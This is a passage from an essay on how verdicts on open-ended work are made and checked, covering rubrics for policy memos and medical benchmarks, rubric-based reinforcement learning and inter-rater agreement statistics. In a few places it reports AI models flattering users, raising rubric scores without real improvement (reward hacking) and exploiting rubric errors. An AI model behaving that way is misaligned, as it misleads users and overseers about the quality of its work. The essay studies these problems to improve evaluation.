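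The verdict also depends heavily on who sits on the panel. Kaufman and Baer report two of their studies, in which experts and more than 100 college students rated poems and short stories. The students' combined ratings were highly consistent, but their correlation with the experts' ratings was only 0.22 for poems, compared with 0.71 for stories (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). If a panel's agreement defines creativity, neither panel was wrong about the poems, because each defined a different property.

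Kaufman and Baer don't accept that conclusion. They say experts should prevail when the two groups disagree, and that little would follow if non-experts all agreed that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium. They also say experts collectively define what is creative in their field. These claims can both be true only if something besides agreement determines who the experts are. For this they appeal to ordinary practice, in which prize committees and galleries rely on experts and the only higher authority is other experts.

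In *A Scattered CAT*, a review of the consensual assessment technique, Cseh and Jeffries (2019) found no settled answer to how much or what type of experience makes a judge suitable. They describe a study in which novices' and critics' ratings of films correlated very highly, although the critics gave much lower scores. The two panels would rank the films similarly, but a rule such as "accept anything above seven" would let through far more films if the novices judged.

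Kaufman and Baer also concede that a field may need a new generation to recognise its greatest achievements. If the experts' agreement is what makes work creative, such work became creative when opinion changed, and the older experts made no mistake, though most people would say they had. Hennessey and colleagues come close to accepting this conclusion, since they hold that all judgements of creativity are relative to a time and place. The position is consistent, but anyone who takes it can't also say that the older experts overlooked something.

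The ruling fits parts of the running examples. The teacher's mark determines what goes on the student's record, a funding body's decision determines which research programme gets the money, and the council's vote determines whether the city will charge drivers. But none of these decisions makes a historical claim true, an AI system safer or the air cleaner.

One objection to defining good work as work the judge scores highly is that flattery then counts as success. An essay that gets eight out of ten because it praises the teacher's own book would be a good essay by this definition. AI systems can also learn to flatter, and researchers have found that some deployed chatbots tell users what they want to hear.

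One reply is that pleasing the judge is sometimes the whole point. If somebody asks for a poem to read at her birthday party and loves the result, it would be odd to tell her she is wrong. A second reply draws on Rawls's condition that people must actually carry out a pure procedure properly. A loaded die doesn't produce a fair winner, even though nobody could have said who should have won. Similarly, if a school hid the names of students and teachers from one another and forbade students to appeal to the marker in their essays, a flattering essay would break the rules.

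The second reply is limited because somebody has to choose the rules. Good arguments and flattery both raise the mark, so whoever forbids only flattery needs a reason. The natural reason is that a good argument makes an essay better and flattery doesn't. Anyone who gives that reason believes that essays have a quality apart from the mark, and is no longer treating the verdict as a mere ruling.

### The verdict as a measurement

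Let Q(x, y) be the quality of work y as a response to request x, and suppose this quality exists whether or not anyone has judged it. The verdict is then evidence about Q. Checking is easy if, at low cost, the judge can meet the following standard for two works y and y′:

if |Q(x, y) − Q(x, y′)| ≥ δ, then P(the judge picks the better work) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here δ is the smallest difference in quality that the judge has to detect, and ε is the error rate we are willing to tolerate. If quality runs from 0 to 100, δ is 10 and ε is 0.1, then a judge comparing an essay of quality 70 with one of quality 55 must pick the better one at least nine times out of ten. The definition requires nothing when the essays are at 70 and 65, because the difference is smaller than δ. A judge who tosses a coin has an error rate of 0.5, so a useful ε must be well below that.

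The margin δ is there because borderline cases can be hard to judge even when the task is easy. A comment under the post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the example of a pile of sand that has to be more than 6 inches tall. Anyone can see that a 12-inch pile qualifies, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and some thought about what "tall" means. The customer can avoid this problem by asking for a taller pile.

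However, small errors can add up. Suppose an AI system revises an essay five times, and each time the judge compares the new version with the one before. Each revision could make the essay 9 points worse without the judge violating the standard, because 9 is below the margin. An essay that started at 90 could end at 45. Comparing the last version with the original would probably expose the decline, because 45 points is far above the margin.

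The definition also covers every pair of works, which is more than most tests of a judge establish. Suppose one essay in 100 is weak but fools the judge completely. Someone who tests the judge on ordinary essays will hardly notice. But if a system writes 200 essays and keeps the judge's favourite, the chance that at least one of the 200 fools the judge is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Another comment in the sand pile discussion raises a similar worry about asking for a clearer case, because an adversary may be looking for exactly the work that fools the person checking it.

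Treating the verdict as a measurement suits the traffic forecast in the policy memo, because the city can eventually count the cars. It also suits the essay's claims about dates and printers. It is less clear that a research direction has a single quality, but we can at least say that we would want to know how much each programme would contribute to making AI systems safe. The approach doesn't suit the memo as a whole, because there is no single Q for the judge to estimate until somebody decides how to weigh the residents' interests.

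*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training AI models to write fiction, starts with a quality function Q that gives each response a number between 0 and 1. A sceptic may fairly object that nobody can observe this quality directly. In the paper's experiments, Q is the score that a stronger AI model, such as GPT-5.2, gives the response on a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. So when the researchers measure how well a judge tracks quality, they are measuring how well that judge agrees with another judge.

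But their results also show why people find it hard to do without Q. When they trained a small model against one fixed rubric, its rubric score rose steadily, but its stories showed no consistent improvement over the untrained model's when GPT-5.2 compared them. Motwani and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the model raised its score without the improvement the score was supposed to track. If the rubric score were a ruling, the training would have been a success, and we can call it a failure only by comparing the score with something else.

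A judge's verdict can be compared with other rough signs of Q instead of with Q itself. Before thermometers, people could tell that boiling water was hotter than a bath, and several rough signs of heat agreed. Using a different training method, Motwani and colleagues found that human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, and AI judges also reported improvement. This agreement is some evidence that the judges were responding to a real difference in the stories, not just a quirk of one judge. It is weaker evidence that the stories were better, since people and AI models may be impressed by the same superficial effects.

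A practical test of whether Q means anything is to ask what discovery would show that the judge was wrong. For a traffic forecast, it would be a count of the cars, and for a quotation, the page of the book. For a limerick that a panel thought funny, the only one might be that other people didn't laugh. If nobody can think of one, it would be more honest to report that the panel liked the work and make no claim about its quality.

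### The verdict as a forecast

A verdict can be mistaken even if quality is only a matter of what people think. The teacher may give an essay eight out of ten today and realise next week, after reading the sources, that it deserved a five. Her verdict today is a forecast of the verdict she would reach with more time and information, which we write as J*(x, y).

It is too slow to wait for J* every time, so the question is whether a short argument can get her there. Suppose she starts undecided, and set a limit on length, such as one page. Checking is easy if

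1. some argument within the limit brings her to the verdict J*(x, y), and
2. no argument within the limit brings her to a different verdict.

Subset sum meets the first condition when the answer is yes, because the numbers 4, 17 and 38 are a short argument that some subset adds up to 59. It meets the second because no list of numbers will persuade a careful person that a wrong total is right. Unlike NP, this definition also requires a short argument when J* is a rejection.

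With essays, by contrast, it is usually easier to show that a flaw exists than to show that there are none. Half a page is enough to show the teacher that a quotation is invented, and she will lower the mark. It is much harder to convince her in half a page that the essay contains no invented quotations, misleading omissions or confusion between cause and coincidence.

In the discussion under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, participants disagreed about how often people recognise a flaw once somebody has pointed it out. An optimist had looked at entries in a contest for writing innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that lay people could recognise the trick fairly quickly once shown it. A sceptic cited juries, which hear lawyers attack each other's reasoning but which the sceptic still considered very unreliable. Another participant replied that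 juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as the court explaining the criteria badly or the jurors ignoring them. The sceptic also observed that we would tend not to notice flaws that are hard to recognise, even if they were common. None of this is systematic evidence, but the last point is a good reason not to be very reassured by the contest.

The condition that no short argument misleads is hard to meet. Someone deciding whether to take a job abroad while a parent is ill might be moved by "You'll always regret turning this down", and just as easily by "You'll never forgive yourself for leaving". These short arguments support opposite choices, so advice on this decision isn't easy to check in this sense, even if the person would reach a stable decision after a month's thought. Proposals to have AI systems debate in front of a human judge try to rely on a weaker condition, since an opponent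 can answer a misleading argument.

A research direction may fail the other condition. If it would take two years of experiments to change the judge's mind, a one-page argument can't replace them. The memo's arithmetic does better, but judges with different values may not share a single J* for the memo as a whole.

A verdict can also be accurate as a forecast of the judge's considered opinion but wrong as a measurement. A physicist in 1870 who believed in the luminiferous aether would probably still have believed in it after another year of reading, so the quick verdict would have correctly predicted the considered one even though the aether does not exist.

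Critics can object that "more time and information" doesn't determine a single verdict. The teacher could read more historians, discuss the essay with a colleague who likes bold arguments, or reread it after a night's sleep, and she might arrive at a different mark each time. She would also get more time and information from a week with a skilled salesman. If we exclude the salesman because he manipulates people, we need an account of what counts as good reasoning.

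The best reply is to specify the process beforehand. A school could define J* as the mark a teacher gives after spending two days with the cited books and an hour with a colleague whose job is to disagree. That makes J* definite, and the school can test quick marks by carrying out the full process on a sample of essays. In some cases the choice of process hardly matters. For example, any sensible process would expose an invented quotation. If sensible processes lead to different marks, the school should say which one it chose and not claim to know what mark a teacher would reach through reflection in general.

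The drawback of this reply is that once the school treats the result of the two-day process as correct by definition, that result is a ruling and cannot be wrong, whereas the quick mark still can be. Flattery therefore remains a problem, though a milder one. It can sway a vain teacher over two days as well as in ten minutes, but a colleague who disagrees with her for an hour has a chance to point this out.

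### One piece of work, several kinds of verdict

A single task often needs more than one kind of verdict. In the printing-press essay, a judgement about whether a quotation appears on the cited page is a measurement, with very little room for doubt. A verdict on the argument about the Reformation may be best treated as a forecast of whether a historian would find it sound after reading the sources. The style may have no standard beyond the intended readers' taste, in which case it is good if they like it. The mark on the student's record is a ruling, which stands even if the teacher later disagrees with it.

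One overall number hides these differences. Suppose one essay gets 4 for accuracy and 10 for style, and another gets 8 and 6. Both average 7, so the average doesn't show that a reader who wants to learn about the Reformation should choose the second. Averaging also makes scoring errors harder to investigate, because a fact-checker can check the accuracy score but not the style score, and the average combines them.

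Rules can combine different kinds of verdict in one decision. *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence* (Lenta and Beck, 2006) discusses a puzzle about cricket that Colin Radford devised. A batsman is out if a fielder catches the ball off his bat before it touches the ground. He is also out if his leg stops a ball that would have hit the stumps, unless the ball touched the bat first. Suppose a ball that would have hit the stumps strikes the batsman's leg, and a fielder catches it. The umpire sees all this clearly but can't tell whether the ball brushed the bat before it hit the leg. If it did, the batsman is out caught, and if it didn't, he is out leg before wicket. The umpire therefore knows that the batsman is out. But the laws of cricket require him to be certain which way the batsman is out, so he apparently has to let him stay.

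The umpire can be wrong about whether the ball touched the bat, but the laws make his decision depend on whether he is certain, which is a fact about his own mind. Institutions that judge fuzzy work often have similar rules. If a funding body supports only proposals about which no reviewer has serious doubts, we may learn more from a rejection about the reviewers' doubts than about the proposal. A developer who trains an AI system on those rejections as if they measured quality would teach it to write proposals that raise no doubts, which isn't the same as proposing good research.

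In the policy memo, a verdict on the traffic forecast is a measurement, but how much weight to give each group of residents is for the elected council to decide. An AI judge that scores the whole memo out of ten also makes that decision, without saying so.

The advice about the job abroad shows how little a developer can learn from a single verdict. The chatbot may be right or wrong about the visa rules, and it may have guessed well or badly what the person would want after thinking it over. The decision itself belongs to the person. If they press the thumbs-up button ten minutes later, the developer learns that they liked the answer, but not whether the visa rules were correct or whether the person will be glad of the advice in a year.

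## Writing the criteria down

A student whose essay gets seven out of ten can't tell whether it lost points for its facts, its argument or its style. So teachers often write a rubric and mark the essay on one criterion at a time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement and sorts them by how finely they divide the work. A holistic rubric produces a single overall judgement. An analytic one scores dimensions such as accuracy and style separately, and an atomic one consists of yes-or-no questions. Atomic rubrics suit LLM judges, which can answer thousands of small questions cheaply.

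### A rubric for the policy memo

Suppose an official wants a rubric for memos on whether the city should charge drivers. She can start with some old memos that the council found useful and some that it didn't, and name the differences. Perhaps the useful ones cited sources for their traffic forecasts, and the others ended with a recommendation for further study. She turns each difference into a yes-or-no question, assigns it points by importance, and tries the list on memos she hasn't used yet. If the scores look wrong, she changes the questions and tries again.

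Finding the right number of criteria also takes some trial and error. In a pilot for *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test of medical language models, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that lists with too few criteria missed the core of a case, while lists with too many spread the score over minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, so they settled on 30.

The score is usually the number of points earned divided by the maximum:

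score(x, y) = ∑ p_i c_i(x, y) / ∑ max(p_i, 0)

Here p_i is the number of points for item i, and c_i(x, y) is 1 if work y meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. An item with negative points describes a fault. It can lower the numerator but doesn't count in the denominator, so work that meets every positive item and has none of the faults scores 1.

| Item | Points | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
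| Recommends a charge and gives its amount, hours and area | 4 | Yes | No |
| Forecasts the effect on traffic and cites a source | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates the yearly revenue from the charge | 4 | Yes | No |
| Names at least three groups that would gain or lose | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the charge with an alternative | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | 20 | 18/20 = 0.9 | 12/20 = 0.6 |

Memo A scores 0.9 but is a poor memo. Its forecast comes from a city with an underground railway, where drivers who left their cars at home could take the train. This city has only a few crowded buses. Memo B's writer noticed the difference, so she recommends buying more buses before considering a charge, and works out what they would cost. She loses eight points because the official assumed that a good memo would recommend a charge. Rittel and Webber warned that people's description of a problem depends on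 the solution they have in mind, and a rubric can depend on it in the same way.

The official can revise the list. The first item becomes "makes a recommendation specific enough to vote on". She adds "and explains convincingly why the forecast should hold in this city" to the second. The third becomes "estimates the cost or revenue of what it recommends". Memo B now gets 20 out of 20 and Memo A gets 12.

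The new rubric is better but harder to apply. Anyone can see whether a memo cites a source, but deciding whether an explanation is convincing takes some knowledge of traffic. The judge still has to use judgement, though on a narrower question than "Is this a good memo?" The verdict is also easier to inspect, since a councillor who thinks Memo A deserved more can see which item it lost six points on and dispute that item.

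How many points each item gets is another fuzzy choice. A memo that lacks only the budget and a memo that lacks only the affected groups both score 16 out of 20. If the official moves one point from the budget item to the groups item, the first memo scores 17 and the second 15. She can't use traffic data to decide whether to make that change. Neither version of the rubric mentions ambulances, so a memo that doesn't exempt them from the charge can still get full marks.

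### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies the same method to answers about health on a much larger scale. According to Zheng and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, most of which came from language models. Each conversation has its own rubric, with a median of 11 items, each worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A response gains seven points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

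Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through a case in which a user asks about a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric has four items: telling the user to call for help within the first two sentences (+10), failing to direct the user to emergency help (−10), mentioning fluids to support blood pressure (+7), and giving a specific dose of clotting factor (+8). The response mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't say to call for help. Its score is therefore

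(−10 + 7) / (10 + 7 + 8) = −3/25 = −0.12.

If the response had begun by telling the user to call the emergency team, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. The two items about calling for help together make a difference of 20 points, twice the maximum for a single item. Writing two items about one omission is therefore another way to give it more weight, whether or not the physicians intended that.

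How to treat a negative score is also a choice. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes a protocol that keeps negative scores and gives every conversation equal weight in the average. Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode raises negative scores to zero. A model that gave the answer above and one perfect answer would average 0.44 by the first method and 0.5 by the second, which penalizes a dangerous answer no more than a useless one.

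Long answers also complicate scoring, because they have more chances to mention whatever an item covers. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, adjusts each score for response length.

Physicians can't grade tens of thousands of items every time somebody tests a model, so a language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether a response meets each one. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians', and Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on a random sample of 3,000 examples, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.681 against one another. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4.1 can stand in for a physician when judging whether a response meets an item. The physicians' score also means that they often disagreed with one another, even though their colleagues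 had already reduced each question to yes or no.

The check doesn't show that the physicians chose the right items or weights. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, criticises HealthBench because its writers gave no transparent reason for ranking one item above another and didn't tie items to the strength of the medical evidence. GAPS instead generates its items from clinical guidelines. A guideline supplies a reason for each item, but the doctors who wrote it also had to decide what mattered most.

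HealthBench also labels each item with the kind of quality it concerns. Agnoli and colleagues used the rubrics to grade the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Their main failing was leaving out things the physicians wanted, which the overall score alone wouldn't have shown.

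### From grading answers to training on the grades

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) went further and used the rubric score as the reward in reinforcement learning. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and about as many science questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, usually with seven or eight items. The model being trained then wrote 16 answers to the question, and a judge model scored them with the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues point out that training against an exact test is a special case of this method, in which the rubric has one item that a program can check.

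In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% when the judge gave each training answer only an overall mark, 31.7% when the judge could compare the answer with a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge used a rubric based on the reference answer. With a rubric that a model wrote without seeing the reference answer, the score was 32.0%. Showing the judge a reference answer therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement that the best rubric gave over an overall mark alone.

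Rubric training also beat training on scores given without a rubric by up to 7%, in relative terms, on multiple-choice science questions that have a right answer. This suggests that the model learned more than how to satisfy lists of items. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so its results alone are weaker evidence of this.

The weights made little difference. Removing the labels that marked items as essential, important or optional gave a score of 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. However, an average over a thousand conversations can hide cases where the weights decide which of two answers wins.

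Mistakes in a rubric matter more in training than in testing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, explain that an error in applying an item only adds noise to the evaluation of finished answers, but a model in training can learn to exploit a systematic error. Gunjal and colleagues print a sample science question about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The rubric awards four points for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility, so a model could lose those points by saying that immulcifiers don't exist and earn them by answering as if they did. Even a sensible item can lead to reward hacking if a model can satisfy its wording without giving a better answer.

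### Scoring items separately or giving one mark

A judge can use a rubric in two ways. It can answer each item separately and let a program add up the points, or it can read the whole rubric and give one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall with the second method. They found the first method's fixed weights brittle but easier to interpret, and left the choice to the user.

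When criteria are separate items, a program can also check some of them. Yu and colleagues, who train models to answer questions about images, use a language model to extract the relevant value from the answer, such as a time or a number. A program then compares that value with the correct one. They hide the correct value from the language model so that it can't copy it. Only the remaining items go to a judge.

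The main argument for one overall mark is that a single flaw can ruin a piece of work. Adding up points lets enough minor virtues make up for any flaw, which is how Memo A reached 0.9. Yu and colleagues address this by labelling some items as essential and giving zero to any answer that fails one of them. This works if somebody can say in advance which items are essential.

Zheng and colleagues set a minimum instead. A response gets no credit unless it meets at least 10 of the 30 items, and each further item adds credit. To choose the minimum, they asked one group of physicians to answer 285 of the cases and another group to grade the answers. On average, the physicians' answers met 10.19 items, or 34%.

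That is surprisingly low. The physicians may have written hurried answers, or the rubrics may list many things that a competent doctor would leave out. On another sample of cases, physicians judged that answers from 11 AI models met more than half the items. The models may have done better simply because they write more, so the result doesn't show that they are better doctors. Zheng and colleagues describe the threshold as a measure of coverage, not a standard of clinical safety.

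### General or specific items, and who should write them

A general item such as "the response is concise" saves work because it applies to any question, and it makes scores on different questions easier to compare. But Gunjal and colleagues found that training with the same general list for every question worked less well than training with a separate rubric for each. General items can also make answers look better than they are. The 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested met 60.2% of the recurring items on topics such as communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the items about the clinical content of each case.

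Specific items are expensive if experts write them. In the Chinese benchmark, a physician spent roughly 8 to 16 hours writing a case with its rubric, and a colleague another 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. All 2,500 cases cost about 1.6 million yuan to construct.

Early results with model-written rubrics are encouraging. In an experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, Gunjal and colleagues got 35.9% by training with model-written rubrics based on reference answers, and 34.8% with physicians' rubrics. Without reference answers, the model-written rubrics did worse. It seems that models can turn a good answer into a rubric fairly well but still need somebody to supply the answer.

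*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automated the process on a larger scale and produced about 110,000 rubrics. Several models first write candidate items for each question, using a sample answer to keep the items relevant. A model then merges the lists and removes duplicates and conflicts. Finally, a model examines two high-scoring answers and adds items that distinguish exceptional answers from good ones. This step matters because a model can learn nothing further from a rubric that gives every decent answer full marks.

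To test their rubrics, Li and colleagues substituted them for the original ones on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*. A model trained with the new rubrics scored 62.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.7 with the old ones. Since the questions were the same, the improvement probably came from the rubrics. After the full training, a model with 14 billion parameters scored 69.3, above the 67.2 reported for OpenAI's GPT-5. That comparison is less convincing, because the smaller model had been trained to satisfy rubrics and HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics. The last step of writing the rubrics may also miss virtues that earlier items overlook, because it relies on answers that scored well on those items.

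### Absolute scores or comparisons

A teacher may find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to say whether either deserves a seven. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, argue that absolute scores for open-ended work are hard to keep consistent from one question, criterion or use of the judge to the next. Their system writes a new rubric for every pair of answers. A language model identifies the main differences between the two and writes weighted items about them, following a general guide that the researchers call a meta-rubric. It then gives each item a value v_k from −2 to 2, depending on which answer does better and by how much. A program combines the values, using the weights w_k:

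s = ∑ w_k v_k / ∑ w_k

For the two memos, the model might write one item on whether the forecast suits this city, with weight 3, and another on whether the memo gives enough detail for a vote, with weight 1. If Memo B is much better on the first (2) and slightly worse on the second (−1), the weighted average is (3 × 2 − 1 × 1)/4 = 1.25 in favour of Memo B. Nobody had to foresee the problem with the underground railway, because it shows up as a difference between the memos. But if both memos omit the ambulances, the comparison may never reveal the omission.

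Comparisons also can't show that both works are bad, so a council that wants to know whether a memo is good enough needs some absolute standard. Jia and colleagues keep pass-or-fail checks for requirements such as a word limit. Another drawback is the number of comparisons, since comparing 16 answers with one another takes 120. Jia and colleagues need only 15 because they compare every other answer with one picked at random, but the scores then depend partly on which answer is picked. And because the criteria change from pair to pair, the judge could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

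Jia and colleagues report that their system beat earlier reward models on four benchmarks, but an independent test would be more persuasive because they designed the system. It also still depends on human verdicts, since they improved the meta-rubric by testing changes and keeping those that best matched people's preferences on about 2,000 pairs of answers.

### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Whatever its format, a rubric can't reward virtues or penalize faults that it doesn't mention. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that for many tasks nobody can list all the criteria. For example, a program may have to handle endless unusual inputs. They therefore train a second model, a critic, to name one requirement that each piece of work probably fails. An outside check then determines whether the critic is right. If so, the critic is rewarded; otherwise, the reward goes to the model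 that produced the work.

They tried this on short biographies, where the critic picks out a doubtful claim and the check compares it with Wikipedia. For eight-sentence biographies, the larger of their two models reached a factual accuracy of 0.889, compared with 0.867 for a method that checks every claim. It needed about 77,000 checks in training, while the other method needed 439,000.

The method depends on having a way to settle each objection. If a critic points out that the policy memo doesn't exempt ambulances, the official can confirm this by reading the memo. But reading it won't settle an objection that the memo gives too little weight to shopkeepers, so the council has to decide.

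## Measuring whether judges agree

A rubric narrows the questions a judge has to answer, but two judges can still answer them differently, as physicians often did when they applied HealthBench's rubrics. To find out how often judges disagree, one can give the same work to several of them without showing them one another's verdicts. Reliability is the extent to which these verdicts agree. It is easier to measure than validity, the extent to which verdicts reflect the quality they are meant to measure, because measuring reliability doesn't require knowing how good the work is.

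### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose two teachers read the same 100 essays, and each accepts 25 for a school magazine. Their selections have 13 essays in common.

| | Second teacher accepts | Second teacher rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First teacher accepts** | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| **First teacher rejects** | 12 | 63 | 75 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The teachers agree on 13 + 63 = 76 essays, so their raw agreement is 76%. That sounds respectable, but they would often agree even if they picked essays out of a hat. Each accepts a quarter of the essays, so by chance both would accept 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% and both would reject 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%, which makes 62.5% in total. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

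κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.76 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.36.

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often. The two teachers' agreement was 36% of the way from chance to perfect. The second teacher accepted only about half of the essays that the first accepted.

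Kappa can also mislead, especially when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), two people marking a model's answers to maths questions from Japan's national school tests agreed 70% of the time, yet their kappa was 0.00. This would happen if, for example, one accepted all ten answers and the other accepted seven, because chance agreement would also be 70%. If the first marker had rejected just one of the three answers that the second rejected, kappa would have been 0.41. With so few answers, printing the whole table of verdicts is better than relying on either number.

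### Scores and the intraclass correlation

Two judges who score essays out of ten will rarely give exactly the same number, so counting exact matches is too harsh. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Another common measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work:

ICC = V_work / (V_work + V_rest).

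V_work is the variance between the essays' typical scores, and V_rest is the variance among scores for the same essay. If V_work is 2 and V_rest is 3, the intraclass correlation for a single judge is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4.

The intraclass correlation has several versions, which can give very different results. Suppose one teacher gives three essays 5, 6 and 7, and a stricter colleague gives them 3, 4 and 5. The consistency version ignores the constant two-point gap and gives 1. The absolute agreement version counts the gap as error and gives 0.33. The first is suitable for choosing the best essay, and the second for deciding which essays deserve at least a 6.

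Measured agreement also depends on the batch of work being judged. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), pairs of people rated 12 practice conversations between medical students and simulated patients. The intraclass correlations for naturalness, fluency and coherence were all close to zero, ranging from −0.13 to 0.13. Twelve conversations are too few to tell whether the raters had different ideas of fluency or the conversations were about equally fluent, leaving little difference to detect.

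### What more judges can and can't do

If judges' errors are independent, averaging k judges leaves V_work alone and divides V_rest by k. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula, in which ρ is the reliability of one judge and ρ_k the reliability of the average:

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If a single judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.4, the average of six judges' ratings has a reliability of (6 × 0.4)/(1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2.4/3 = 0.8. Reaching 0.9 takes 14 judges. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), one person's ratings of how well AI models had interpreted interview excerpts had a reliability of about 0.5, but the averaged ratings were reliable enough to use.

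Reliability also limits validity. Let T be the average score that a very large group of similar judges would give a piece of work, and let Q again be its underlying ("latent") quality. One judge's score is T plus an error. If that error has nothing to do with Q, then

correlation of the score with Q = √ρ × correlation of T with Q.

A correlation can't exceed 1, so the score's correlation with quality can't exceed √ρ, where ρ is the score's reliability. At a reliability of 0.4, the limit is about 0.63, and for the average of six such judges it is about 0.89. This limit applies to a typical judge in a group of similar ones. An excellent judge among careless ones would agree with them very little but might still be right.

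A score can reach the limit only if T matches Q perfectly, and reliability doesn't measure how well they match. Suppose the judges respond partly to polished prose, so that T has a correlation of only 0.5 with quality. One judge's score then has a correlation of 0.32 with quality, and the average of six judges' scores has a correlation of 0.45. The average of a thousand judges' scores would agree almost perfectly with the average from another thousand, but its correlation with quality would never exceed 0.5. Shared bias counts as agreement in all these statistics, so two programs that mark essays by counting words would have a kappa of 1.

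If the verdict is only a ruling, there is no Q and the limit doesn't apply. Reliability still matters because it shows how much a student's mark depends on who read the essay.

### How well readers agree about essays

Torgerson and Green's *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950) compared 20 readers' marks on 38 essays and found considerable general agreement. It also found signs of three schools of thought about what makes an essay good, though these might have arisen by chance.

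In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) asked 53 distinguished readers to sort 300 papers by college freshmen into nine grades. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. If we treat that as the reliability of one reader, the correlation between a reader's score and the paper's quality can't exceed about 0.56, and it would take nine readers to reach a reliability of 0.8.

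The study deliberately left the marking uncontrolled to find out why educated people disagree, so these figures don't show how closely trained examiners can agree. Diederich and colleagues also found a substantial core of agreement about which papers were better, and five schools of thought that accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards. More than half of the variation was either random or peculiar to a single reader.

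Examining bodies have since tried to reduce such differences. Readers of essays for the American Advanced Placement exams, for example, mark in controlled sessions, and people who have worked with this approach say it shows that readers can agree. They also recommend giving all students the same question and asking each for more than one essay, because a single essay is a small sample of what a student can do.

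Even definite criteria don't guarantee agreement. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes two sets of criteria for judging stories. People who rated stories on five dimensions of psychological depth reached 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works for any number of raters. Experts who applied a set of creativity tests reached only 0.41 on a version of kappa for several raters, with individual tests ranging from 0.27 to 0.66.

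When training does raise agreement, the readers may have learned to judge quality better, or only to mark in the same way. For example, a school could raise agreement by telling all its readers to deduct marks for short essays, which would make the marks more consistent but possibly less accurate as a measure of quality.

### How well professionals agree about real work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, extends the question to ordinary professional work. Its tasks come from experienced people in 44 occupations, and each is based on something they had produced in their jobs. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. A task took a professional seven hours on average, and each comparison took the grader over an hour.

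The researchers scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so opposite verdicts count as 0, and a tie paired with a preference for either side counts as 0.5. On this measure, agreement between experts averaged 70.8%.

Patwardhan and colleagues didn't correct for chance, reasoning that the usual statistics apply less directly to ordered scores. But a weighted kappa can handle ordered scores. If two graders' verdicts were unrelated but had the same mix of wins, ties and losses, they would agree at least 50% of the time. Correcting the observed agreement of 0.708 for chance therefore gives at most (0.708 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.42. That is modest for specialists who spent an hour on each comparison, though they were also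 judging style, layout and relevance, on which professionals may reasonably differ.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, because their work was easier to tell from a professional's. We should therefore expect equally careful graders to agree less as AI systems improve.

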